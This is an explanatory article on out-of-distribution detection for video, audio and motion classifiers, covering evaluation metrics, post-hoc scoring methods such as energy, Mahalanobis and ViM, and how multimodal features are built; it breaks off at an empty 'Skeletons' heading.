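# Out-of-distribution detection for video, audio and motion when known classes vary widely

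## What does out-of-distribution detection do, and how is it judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned in training. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of those classes. For example, a classifier trained to sort short video clips into running and eating will give a clip of a person swimming one of those two labels, possibly with high probability. An OOD detector adds a step that either accepts the clip and keeps the label, or rejects the clip and passes it to a person or a more cautious procedure. In this example, running and eating are the in-distribution (ID), or known, classes, and swimming is out-of-distribution, or unknown.

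### From a clip to a score

A neural network classifies in stages. Its first and largest part turns the clip into a feature, a long vector of numbers that the later stages use in place of the raw pixels or sound. Some systems take several modalities, meaning kinds of input such as video frames, audio, or optical flow (an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next). Each modality then usually has its own extractor, and the classifier works on the vectors joined end to end. The final layer turns the feature into one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ … z_C of C classes into probabilities:

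p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

With logits of 3 for running and 1 for eating, softmax gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. Raising the running logit to 4 changes these to 95% and 5%. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier must split all the probability for a swimming clip between running and eating, and the exponential magnifies a small difference between the two logits. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it chose.

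The same experiment shows why detection is still possible. The noise images got high probabilities, but real digits mostly got higher ones, and a randomly chosen digit outranked a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. The probability ranked inputs fairly well even though it measured confidence poorly, and a detector only needs the ranking. The detector computes a score S(x) for each input x from the probabilities, the logits, the feature or some mixture of them, and accepts x as known if S(x) reaches a threshold η.

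Some scores and several training methods use a prototype, a vector that represents a class. *MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for OOD detection with several modalities, uses the mean of all the features in the class. *DPU* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2024) updates its prototypes batch by batch during training. A mean represents a class well when the class's features are close together, but if "running" covers sprinters on a track, joggers on treadmills and a crowd filmed from a drone, the mean may not be close to any of them.

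### A new class, or a known class filmed differently

A test clip can differ from the training clips because it shows a new class, such as swimming, which the literature calls semantic shift. It can also show a known class under new conditions, such as a runner filmed under floodlights or from a lower camera, which is called covariate shift. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y | X).

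Semantic shift is harder to define formally. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) fixed. This fits the running example badly, since a pool and a horizontal body change the pixels along with the label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, instead describes it as a change in P(Y) that also changes P(X). Detection depends on the change in P(X), because only the input is available at test time.

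Researchers agree that a detector should reject swimming, but agree less on whether it should reject the floodlit runner. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that benchmarks either excluded covariate-shifted inputs or counted them as OOD, although machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training conditions. They proposed that inputs from a known class should still count as known when the lighting, contrast or viewpoint is new. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the same view in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an image benchmark, where a blurry dog still counts as a dog. Usage still varies, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each kind of image corruption as its own family of OOD inputs. Rejecting inputs for covariate shift is also sensible in some applications. The 2021 survey gives the example of medical imaging, where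 a system's makers may want a prediction only for scans that closely match the training scans.

Video benchmarks define what is known by class, so the floodlit runner is known under their rule. *SimMMDG* (Dong, Nejjar and colleagues, 2023) provides a more extreme case with a set of clips in which humans, animals and cartoon figures perform the same seven actions, including running, eating and swimming. Under the class rule, a detector trained on the human clips with swimming left out should accept a running cartoon animal and reject a swimming human, even though the swimming human probably looks more like the training data.

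A class with very varied members blurs the distinction between a new class and an unusual member of a known one. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then a new class according to the labels, but it is also an unusual member of the animal class the network already handles. The same can happen with actions. If the running clips include sprinters, children and dogs on a beach, the simplest rule that separates them all from eating may be that the whole body moves, and swimming, a new class, also fits that rule.

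Variety within a known class can also cause false alarms, since a broad class is more likely to have legitimate members far from anything in the training set. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky hand-picked 31,807 images from 637 new classes, collected in the same way as the known images so that little except the class differed. They compared these with restyled images of known classes at a similar visual distance from the training data. Recent detectors flagged the restyled known objects more readily than the new ones. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's answer did not change, but the picture's score under two recent detectors fell by 38.4% and 39.6% in rank against the unknown images. These results are for still images, but a zoom is a small change compared with the variation in video, where members of one class routinely differ in viewpoint, speed and background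 all at once.

### Near and far unknowns

Benchmarks need clips that are clearly unknown, and Dong and colleagues obtain them for MultiOOD in two ways. For near-OOD, they split the classes of one dataset, such as the 51 actions in HMDB51, which they divide into 25 known and 26 unknown classes. Because both groups come from the same dataset, in principle they differ only in the actions shown. For far-OOD, they treat one dataset as known and draw unknown clips from others, after removing overlapping classes. With HMDB51 as the known dataset, they remove 31 classes from UCF101 and use the remaining 70 as unknown.

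A swimming clip from the same collection as the running clips is near-OOD. A clip of someone washing dishes, filmed by a head-mounted camera for a different project, is far-OOD. The far case mixes semantic and covariate shift, so a detector can do well on it by responding to the camera alone. A good far-OOD result is therefore weaker evidence than a good near-OOD result that a detector can recognise a new action.

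Image researchers define near-OOD and far-OOD differently from video researchers, so near-OOD figures for images and for video do not measure the same thing. In OpenOOD v1.5, the near-OOD examples for one small image dataset come from two other datasets with similar content. The video definition would class them as far-OOD because they come from other datasets. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues stopped sorting datasets by meaning and instead classed a dataset as near-OOD if it was hard for detectors.

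### Open-set recognition

Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes is also the usual test in open-set recognition, a field that grew up alongside OOD detection with its own vocabulary. It requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and to detect unknown ones, which is also what OOD detection requires. Dong and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms in MultiOOD. The survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues comes close to that. It holds that both fields tackle semantic shift, and puts the differences down to benchmark habits, to open-set recognition's reluctance to train on extra data, and to the wider range of tasks that OOD detection takes in. (Anomaly detection is further away: it treats all normal data as one lump and need not tell running from eating.)

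Some researchers distinguish open-set recognition from OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a later survey, reserves open-set recognition for new classes within the same domain, which is roughly near-OOD. Wang and colleagues suggest that open-set recognition is about semantic shift and OOD detection is about covariate shift. But when they ran methods from each field on the other's image benchmarks, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other, which suggests that the practical difference is small. For example, scoring by the highest logit, a method from open-set recognition, did better than scoring by the highest softmax probability on both sets of tests. It ranked a known image above an unknown one 94.4% of the time on the OOD tests and 90.3% on the open-set tests, compared with 93.4% and 88.9% for softmax probability.

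### Counting the errors

Papers on video usually report FPR95, AUROC and ID accuracy. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where a "positive" is a clip that the detector accepts as known. It measures the share of unknown clips that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known test clips, so lower is better.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips of the known classes, running and eating, and 200 clips of swimming, which is unknown. At the threshold used for FPR95, the detector accepts 950 of the known clips and rejects 50. If FPR95 is 30%, it also accepts 60 of the swimming clips, which are then labelled "running" or "eating", and rejects the other 140.

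*Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues, 2026) set a new state of the art on MultiOOD. With HMDB51 as the known set, its method had an average FPR95 of 10.1% on far unknowns and 33.8% on near ones. This gap is typical, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the set-ups train on different numbers of classes. Results on far unknowns ranged from 3.6% for kitchen video to 20.4% for UCF101.

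Some papers reverse the convention. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and OpenOOD v1.5 both treat unknown inputs as positive. Their threshold catches 95% of the unknowns, and their FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly flags. For the clips above, the threshold would be set to catch 190 of the 200 swimming clips, and FPR95 would be the share of running and eating clips flagged at that threshold. That share can't be calculated from the 30%, so two papers' FPR95 figures are comparable only if both use the same convention.

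AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of known clips accepted against the share of unknown clips accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a random known clip scores higher than a random unknown one. Suppose three known clips score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown clips score 0.7 and 0.3. The known clip scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same whichever group is called positive, because swapping the labels and flipping the sign of the scores leaves the same pairs correctly ordered.

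FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. In the near-OOD test on HMDB51, Dong and colleagues found that a score based on distance to the known classes let through fewer unknowns than the highest softmax probability did (an FPR95 of 40.3% against 44.7%) but had a worse AUROC (85.3% against 87.7%). FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring known clips, since those fix the threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs of known and unknown clips. A class with a few very unusual members can therefore raise FPR95 a lot while barely changing AUROC.

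ID accuracy is the share of known test clips that the classifier labels correctly. It shows whether better detection comes with worse classification. On kitchen video, one of the training schemes in MultiOOD cut one detector's FPR95 from 76.9% to 66.2%, but ID accuracy also fell, from 70.2% to 66.2%. FPR95 alone would not have shown this loss of accuracy, and whether the better detection justifies it depends on the application.

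FPR95 and AUROC don't measure whether the classifier labels known classes correctly. If it labels a running clip "eating" and the detector accepts the clip, the result counts as a success under both measures because the clip belongs to a known class. Some researchers prefer to define the task as failure detection, where the detector should reject whatever the classifier gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that no modern detector beats the highest softmax probability by this standard.

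### How many alarms are false

A user of the detector will mostly want to know how often an alarm is correct. That depends on how common unknown clips are, which neither FPR95 nor AUROC takes into account. The table uses the same detector as the count above, with an FPR95 of 30%, and varies only the number of swimming clips per 1,000 known clips.

| Unknown clips | Unknown clips caught | Known clips rejected | Share of alarms that are false |
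|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 50 | 7% |
| 200 | 140 | 50 | 26% |
| 20 | 14 | 50 | 78% |

AUROC would be identical in all three rows. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, also notes that AUROC ignores prevalence, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on it. However, an AUPR score applies only to the mix of known and unknown inputs used in the test. The outlier-exposure paper used one unknown input for every five known ones, the same as the middle row. If unknown actions are much rarer in practice, most alarms will be false, even with a detector that scores fairly well on the benchmark.

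Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, argue that the usual metrics give too little weight to the choice of threshold, and propose one that penalises poor separation between known and unknown scores. FPR95 uses a threshold set so that 95% of the known clips in the evaluation itself are accepted. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, using whatever known clips are available. If those clips all show runners in daylight and the camera later records runners at night, the runners' scores may drop, and the detector will then reject more than the 5% of known clips that the operator planned for.

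## How do the standard scores work?

The standard scores are post-hoc detectors, which compute S(x) from numbers that an already trained classifier produces anyway. They differ mainly in which of those numbers they use. Nearly all date from 2016 to 2023 and come from work on still images, though MultiOOD applies the same formulas to video.

Each formula also implies something about the shape of a class, meaning where the features of its members lie. Papers don't always state this, and it matters when the members of one class differ widely.

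Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize running, skipping and eating, and its logits for three clips, in that class order, are (5, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (8, 7, 3). The table shows the four scores that can be computed from these logits alone. As before, a higher score means the clip is more likely to belong to a known class.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | GEN | MaxLogit | Energy score |
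|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | −1.96 | 5 | 5.0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | −2.48 | 2 | 2.4 |
| (8, 7, 3) | 0.73 | −2.29 | 8 | 8.3 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.9 on the softmax probability rejects the clip with logits (8, 7, 3). A detector with a threshold of 4 on the energy score accepts that clip, and by a wider margin than either of the other two.

### Probabilities

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability, S(x) = max_c p_c, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards one, so inputs that resemble the training data should get confident predictions, and unfamiliar inputs should tend to get less confident ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says the baseline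 was still hard to beat as a general-purpose method five years later.

The clip with logits (8, 7, 3) shows the main problem with using the maximum softmax probability as a score. Its logit for running is four times that of the (2, 1, 0) clip, but its score is barely higher because skipping looks much like running and gets a quarter of the probability. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that this is common when a classifier has hundreds of classes, many of them similar. A low score can then mean that the input is unfamiliar, or only that its exact class is hard to pick.

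GEN, short for generalised entropy, uses more of the probabilities than just the top one. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, define it as

S(x) = −Σ p_m^γ (1 − p_m)^γ,

where the sum runs over the M most probable classes and γ lies between 0 and 1. A term is zero when its probability is exactly 0 or 1, so the best possible score, zero, goes to a prediction that puts everything on one class. With a small γ, each term rises steeply as the probability leaves 0 or 1, and GEN reacts to small departures from certainty that ordinary entropy barely registers. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a software guide to the score, gives γ = 0.1 as the value the original paper recommends, and the table above uses it with all three classes kept.

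Dropping the least probable classes has a large effect on the score. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million still contributes about 0.25 to the sum, while no class can contribute more than about 0.87. Nine hundred such classes would add about 226, and random variation among them would outweigh the classes that matter.

GEN needs only the output probabilities, so it works even on a commercial classifier whose features and training data are secret. But like the softmax baseline, it loses any information carried by the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each method gives the logits (8, 7, 3) and (5, 4, 0) the same score.

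Both scores rely on little beyond the assumption that members of a class lie well away from its borders with other classes. They set no outer limit to a class, so the class probability keeps rising as a feature moves directly away from a border, even past every training example.

### Logits

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed MaxLogit, which skips the softmax and uses the highest logit as the score, S(x) = max_c z_c. This raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a scene classifier with 365 classes, but only from 90.08% to 90.22% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten fairly distinct classes. One would expect this difference if look-alike classes cause the problem.

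The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it (at its usual setting) as

S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)).

The name comes from physics, where energy is the negative of this quantity, so known inputs have low energy. The log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum. It always lies between the highest logit and the highest logit plus log C, so with three classes the energy score and MaxLogit can differ by at most 1.1. Their relation to the softmax baseline is exact:

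log max_c p_c = max_c z_c − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)).

The softmax probability therefore depends only on the small gap between the two logit scores, not on how high both scores are. For the (8, 7, 3) clip, the gap is 8 − 8.32 = −0.32, and exp(−0.32) is the 0.73 found earlier.

Two real images in the energy paper show how much that level can help. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave a known image a softmax probability of 1.0 and an unknown one 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unknown images, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose by only one point, and it fell on two of the six sets.

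The paper also offers a theoretical reason to prefer energy: training lowers the energy of the training inputs, so energy should track how probable an input is under the training distribution. This argument is incomplete because the training loss, −log p_y, doesn't fix the level of the logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. The score therefore depends on networks tending to produce larger logits for familiar inputs. Many networks do this, but the benchmark results below show that some don't.

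It is also unclear whether the energy score is right about the (8, 7, 3) clip. Accepting the clip is correct if it shows a bouncy runner, but if it shows hurdling, an unknown action that partly resembles both running and skipping, the split probability was a useful warning.

The logit for class c is a weighted sum of the entries of the feature vector h plus a constant, z_c = w_c·h + b_c. Scoring by logits therefore assumes that the features of every member of a class extend far along one direction, the weight vector w_c. Moving a feature at right angles to w_c does not change the logit, however far the feature ends up from the training data.

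### Distances between features

Distance scores do set an outer limit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which pools every training example's deviation from its own class mean. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

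S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The inverse of Σ gives less weight to distance along directions in which features vary more. Suppose the deviations have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another. A feature 3 units from the mean gets a squared distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis and 9 if it lies along the second.

Lee and colleagues justify the formula by treating each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean and a shared covariance. The log-density of class c is then, up to a constant,

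−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in h, like a network's final layer, so Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier. This doesn't show that a softmax classifier's features are Gaussian, and the paper says only that they "might" be. Unlike a score based on softmax, a distance keeps the term that cancels, which grows as h moves far out in any direction.

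Current benchmarks use a simpler version of the Mahalanobis method than the one that made it well known. Lee and colleagues also changed each input slightly to raise its score, and combined distances from several layers of the network. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and photographs of house numbers as the unknown set, the softmax baseline had an FPR95 of 67.5%. The distance alone reduced this to 45.5%, and the two additions reduced it further to 3.6%. Most later work uses the distance without the additions.

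Of the standard scores, this one makes the most specific assumption about the shape of the classes. It assumes that each class is a single ellipsoid around its mean and that all the ellipsoids have the same size and orientation.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) checked this assumption on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, to explain why the score works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. On NINCO, a set of unknown images screened to exclude known objects, the score had an FPR95 of 31.3% with one network and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier.

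The difference lay in the lengths of the features. In a Gaussian cloud with a thousand dimensions, the squared length of a feature is a sum of a thousand terms whose fluctuations mostly average out, so all members of a class should have nearly the same length. SwinV2-B's feature lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes, and its individual class covariances also differed much more from the shared covariance than those in the network where the score worked. Shorter features got better scores, whether or not the image was known. This is why the method fails on plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network very little and so produce short features that pass as known.

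Mahalanobis++ divides every feature by its length, ĥ = h/‖h‖, before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. This normalisation lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also cut the network's failures on noise and other trivially unknown images from 10 of 17 tests to none. Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks tested, and two of the three exceptions already had well-behaved feature lengths. Mahalanobis++ still assumes one ellipsoid per class, with the same shape for every class, but the normalised features fit that assumption better.

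The k-nearest-neighbours score does without means altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on the features of each class, and the features failed it. They store the normalised features of all the training examples and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one:

S(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖.

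On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, this gave an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the plain Mahalanobis distance on the same network. Retraining the network with a loss that pulls members of a class together lowered the average to 11.1%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that distances between the raw features of an ordinary classifier work poorly, and that both normalisation and compact classes matter.

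A class can have any shape under this score, including several separate clumps. But the score relies on having at least k training examples close to wherever genuine members of the class may fall. If only 20 of the running clips show treadmills and k is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of a new treadmill clip must show something else, and may be far away.

### Changed activations

ReAct and ASH alter the feature first and then apply one of the logit scores, usually energy. ReAct, from 2021, puts a ceiling b on every entry of the feature,

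h̃_j = min(h_j, b),

with b chosen from the training data. Its premise is that unknown inputs often owe their high logits to a few abnormally large entries. Take three entries that count equally towards running. An unknown clip with entries 0.5, 0.8 and 9 gets a logit of 10.3, and a known one with 1.8, 1.9 and 1.5 gets 5.2. A ceiling of 2 cuts the unknown clip's logit to 3.3 and leaves the known clip's alone.

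ASH, from 2023, goes to work on the small entries. As Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe it, the method sets entries below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest by a factor that depends on the input's own activations:

h̃_j = r·h_j if h_j ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

ReAct and ASH both keep the logit scores' assumption about direction, and each adds another. ReAct assumes that a single activation ceiling suits every class, including any class whose genuine members sometimes produce very strong activations. ASH assumes that the largest activations contain the information that identifies a class and that the rest can be discarded.

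### Logits and features together

ViM, from 2022, combines the energy score with a feature vector's distance from a smaller subspace that contains most of the variation in the training features. Principal component analysis finds this subspace. The part of a new feature vector h that lies outside it is the residual, r(h). An input with a large residual combines features in a way the training data rarely did.

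ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α, which puts it on the same scale as the highest logits in the training set, and treats the result as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. The softmax probability of this extra class is

1 / (1 + exp(log Σ exp(z_c) − α‖r(h)‖)),

so ranking inputs by it is the same as ranking them by

S(x) = log Σ exp(z_c) − α‖r(h)‖,

which is how Liu and colleagues write the score in the GEN paper. In the example, the (8, 7, 3) clip would score 6.3 if its scaled residual were 2, and 1.3 if it were 7. In the second case it would fall below the (5, 1, 0) clip unless that clip also had a large residual. This is some help with the hurdler, since strong logits no longer settle the matter.

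The shape assumption behind ViM's residual is that the features of all known classes lie near one common subspace. The arrangement of any single class within that subspace does not affect the residual.

### Current rankings

The table compares these scores on image and video benchmarks. The AUROC figures for images come from Kim and Yoon, who averaged ImageNet results over one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and two transformers. The FPR95 figures are Müller and Hein's averages over 44 ImageNet networks. The video figures are near-OOD results from Dong and colleagues, who joined the features of video frames and optical flow. All values are percentages.

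| Score | ImageNet, 3 networks (AUROC) | ImageNet, 44 networks (FPR95) | CIFAR-100 (AUROC) | UCF101 video (AUROC) | Kinetics-600 video (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.8 | 52.7 | 78.7 | 95.7 | 76.2 |
| GEN | 84.7 | 43.6 | 80.2 | 95.5 | 75.3 |
| MaxLogit | 78.1 | 49.0 | 80.3 | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| Energy | 73.6 | 53.0 | 80.3 | 96.1 | 75.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.2 | 42.5 | 66.9 | 97.1 | 35.8 |
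| Mahalanobis++ | 87.8 | 34.9 | 82.8 | – | – |
| k-nearest neighbours | 83.4 | 48.9 | 78.4 | 96.9 | 74.6 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 51.0 | 80.3 | 95.9 | 73.8 |
| ASH | 45.2 | 90.7 | 81.7 | 94.0 | 76.2 |
| ViM | 85.9 | 41.9 | 79.2 | 97.7 | 75.5 |

Mahalanobis++ is the strongest of these in all three image columns, and Müller and Hein found it the best method outright on 30 of their 44 networks. Kim and Yoon's own score, MahaVar, improves on it slightly by adding a bonus for inputs whose distances to the classes vary a lot. They add this bonus because a known input should be close to one class and far from the rest. MahaVar reaches 88.6% on ImageNet and 83.8% on CIFAR-100.

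The energy score does worse on ImageNet than its early results suggested. On average it is now level with the softmax baseline or behind it, but results vary widely between models. For one convolutional network (ConvNeXtV2-B) that was first trained on a much larger image collection, energy had a lower FPR95 than softmax (27.2% against 36.5%). For the same architecture without that extra training, energy had the higher FPR95 (70.8% against 58.8%). One would expect such variation if the training loss does not fix the overall level of the logits and the rest of the training recipe determines it.

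ASH is a more extreme case. It was among the best scores on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of about 90%, but its AUROC on both transformers was 23%, far below chance. This is probably because a transformer's final features can be negative, unlike a ResNet's, so removing everything below a threshold also removes large negative values. Anyone choosing a score from a published table should check which kind of network produced the results.

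Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on small-image datasets and found that no family of scores was always best. On convolutional networks, energy and MaxLogit did best against unknowns similar to the known classes, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the unknowns grew more distant. On transformers, residual scores such as ViM were among the best at every distance. Mahalanobis++ usually beat the plain Mahalanobis distance but was rarely the best score on the small-image datasets, whereas on ImageNet it ranked first more often than any other score. They also tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from the geometry of the training features alone, which worked when they moved from one convolutional network to another.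 On 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size.

On video, most of the scores perform similarly, so changing the formula gains little. With 129 known and 100 unknown actions from Kinetics-600, a large collection of action clips, every score except Mahalanobis falls between 73.8% and 76.2%. Mahalanobis is second only to ViM on UCF101, but it is far below chance on Kinetics-600 and also below chance, at 43.0%, on kitchen video. On those last two datasets, it tends to place unknown clips closer to the training data than known ones. Feature length could be the cause, since unknown clips with short features would look close to every class mean, as images did with SwinV2-B. Dong and colleagues tested Mahalanobis only without normalisation, so their results don't show whether feature length is responsible.

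## How are video, sound and motion prepared for a detector?

For video, the feature depends on early choices about which frames to sample, how to estimate motion, and how to reduce several seconds to one vector. These choices determine which differences between clips a detector can respond to. An example is a ten-second clip of a person running, with sound, processed by the pipeline that Dong and colleagues use in MultiOOD.

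### Frames

The frames go into SlowFast, a convolutional network from 2019 with two pathways. The slow pathway takes a few widely spaced frames and computes many channels for each, which suits appearance, such as the runner's clothes and the track. The fast pathway takes frames several times as often but computes far fewer channels, which suits movement. In a common setting, the slow pathway takes 4 frames and the fast pathway 32 from a stretch of 64. At 30 frames a second, the stretch lasts about two seconds, or a fifth of the running clip. The system uses the rest of the clip only if it samples more stretches and combines the results.

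### Optical flow

The same frames also go through TV-L1, an optical-flow algorithm from 2007. For each pixel x, it looks for a displacement u(x) = (u₁, u₂) between two consecutive frames, with brightness I₀ and I₁, by minimising

Σₓ ( λ·|I₁(x + u(x)) − I₀(x)| + |∇u₁(x)| + |∇u₂(x)| ).

The first term is small if the pixel keeps its brightness as it moves. The other two, the total variation, are small if neighbouring pixels move alike, and λ sets the balance between the first term and the total variation. Because the formula uses absolute values rather than squares, the flow can change abruptly at the runner's outline, and a few pixels that vanish behind a leg don't spoil the estimate. Dong and colleagues compute flow at 24 frames a second and pass it to a second SlowFast network with only the slow pathway.

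Optical flow removes colour and texture, so a runner in red and a runner in blue look the same, but it keeps speed and camera movement. A runner who moves twice as fast produces displacements twice as long, and a camera that follows the runner keeps the runner almost still in the frame and makes the background appear to move.

Feng and Easwaran (2021), in *WiP Abstract*, built a detector for driving video that uses only optical flow, arguing that colour is close to noise for avoiding collisions. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, reduces each flow field to 24 numbers. Training keeps these numbers close to a fixed reference distribution, and unfamiliar motion tends to push them away from it. The detector accumulates evidence over ten frames before raising an alarm. On 300 simulated driving episodes, it caught 95.8% of the unusual ones with a false-alarm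 rate of 6.3%. An earlier autoencoder method without the flow step caught the same share with a false-alarm rate of 38.7%.

The comparison supports using flow for this purpose, though only in simulation and with a threshold tuned for each detector. The task also differs from recognising a new action, because the system has no classes and should flag events such as rain and turns at a junction, which a class-based benchmark would treat as changes in conditions.

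### Sound

The system converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows and measuring the strength of each frequency in each window. A spectrogram is an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other, in which footsteps appear as a row of vertical stripes and a whistle as a horizontal line. An ordinary image network can process it. Dong and colleagues use ResNet-18, starting from weights trained on VGGSound, a collection of labelled sounds from online videos.

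When a clip contains sounds from two known classes, such as footsteps and music, the classes share the softmax probability, and the clip can score as low as an unknown sound. This problem is less common with objects because a nearby object hides the one behind it, while overlapping sounds add together. *Ensemble Confidence Calibration for Sound Event Detection in Open-environment* (Chen and Yin, 2025) adapts an energy-based confidence measure to unfamiliar scenes and applies it to detecting overlapping sounds.

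### What averaging over time discards

Each extractor computes features for many moments or patches, then usually averages them into one vector. This helps with varied classes because the vector changes little whether a runner appears in the third second or the seventh. However, very different clips can have the same average.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of two points to illustrate how averaging can hide the difference between known and unknown data. Known sequences have one point near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unknown sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them.

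Their remedy is attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the content. For moments z₁ … z_S and a learned query vector w, the pooled vector is

z̄ = Σ a_s z_s, with a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w·z_t).

Attention pooling gives more weight to moments that match the query better. Suppose a known machine clicks once in ten moments, so that its match with some query is 5 at the click and 0 at the other nine moments, while an unknown machine hums steadily and matches at 0.5 throughout. The plain average is 0.5 for both machines, but attention pooling with β = 1 gives 4.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

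AP-OOD pools the whole training set in the same way to get a reference vector μ_j for each query w_j, and computes the distance

d² = Σ_j (w_j·z̄_j − w_j·μ_j)².

Training on known data lowers this distance, and an extra term, −Σ log‖w_j‖², keeps the queries from shrinking to zero. If β is 0 and there are as many queries as feature dimensions, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance computed on plain averages.

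Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on recordings of 15 kinds of machine, each 10 to 12 seconds long. They trained a small transformer to recognise seven of them, with 97.6% accuracy, and used the other eight as unknowns. The transformer divides each spectrogram into patches and produces 128 vectors per recording. AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for the maximum softmax probability. The two methods differ in both pooling and the kind of score, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Their main experiments, on text, come closer to isolating it. For a model that summarises news, the average FPR95 over four sets of unknown documents was 39.7% with the Mahalanobis distance on averaged features and 4.7% with AP-OOD.

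Attention pooling still ignores order, because shuffling the moments doesn't change the weighted sum. Sitting down and standing up contain much the same postures, so the features of individual moments, each covering a short stretch of time, have to capture the difference.

### Joining the inputs

The running clip now has one feature for its frames, one for its flow and one for its sound. Dong and colleagues train a separate classifier on each feature and a joint classifier on all three joined end to end. With M inputs, the training loss is the plain average of the M + 1 cross-entropy losses. Scores based on logits or probabilities use the joint classifier, and scores based on distance use the joined feature. The separate classifiers provide a fallback when an input is missing and make it possible to measure disagreement between modalities.

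The squared Euclidean distance between two joined feature vectors is the sum of the squared distances for each modality. A modality with large or widely spread features can therefore dominate the score even if it carries little information about the action.

The choice of extractor can also matter more than the choice of score. On kitchen clips with video and sound, the energy score had an AUROC of 73.6% with SlowFast and ResNet-18. When Dong and colleagues replaced both with transformers, AUROC fell to 56.4% and classification accuracy fell from 71.1% to 61.0%.

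### Skeletons

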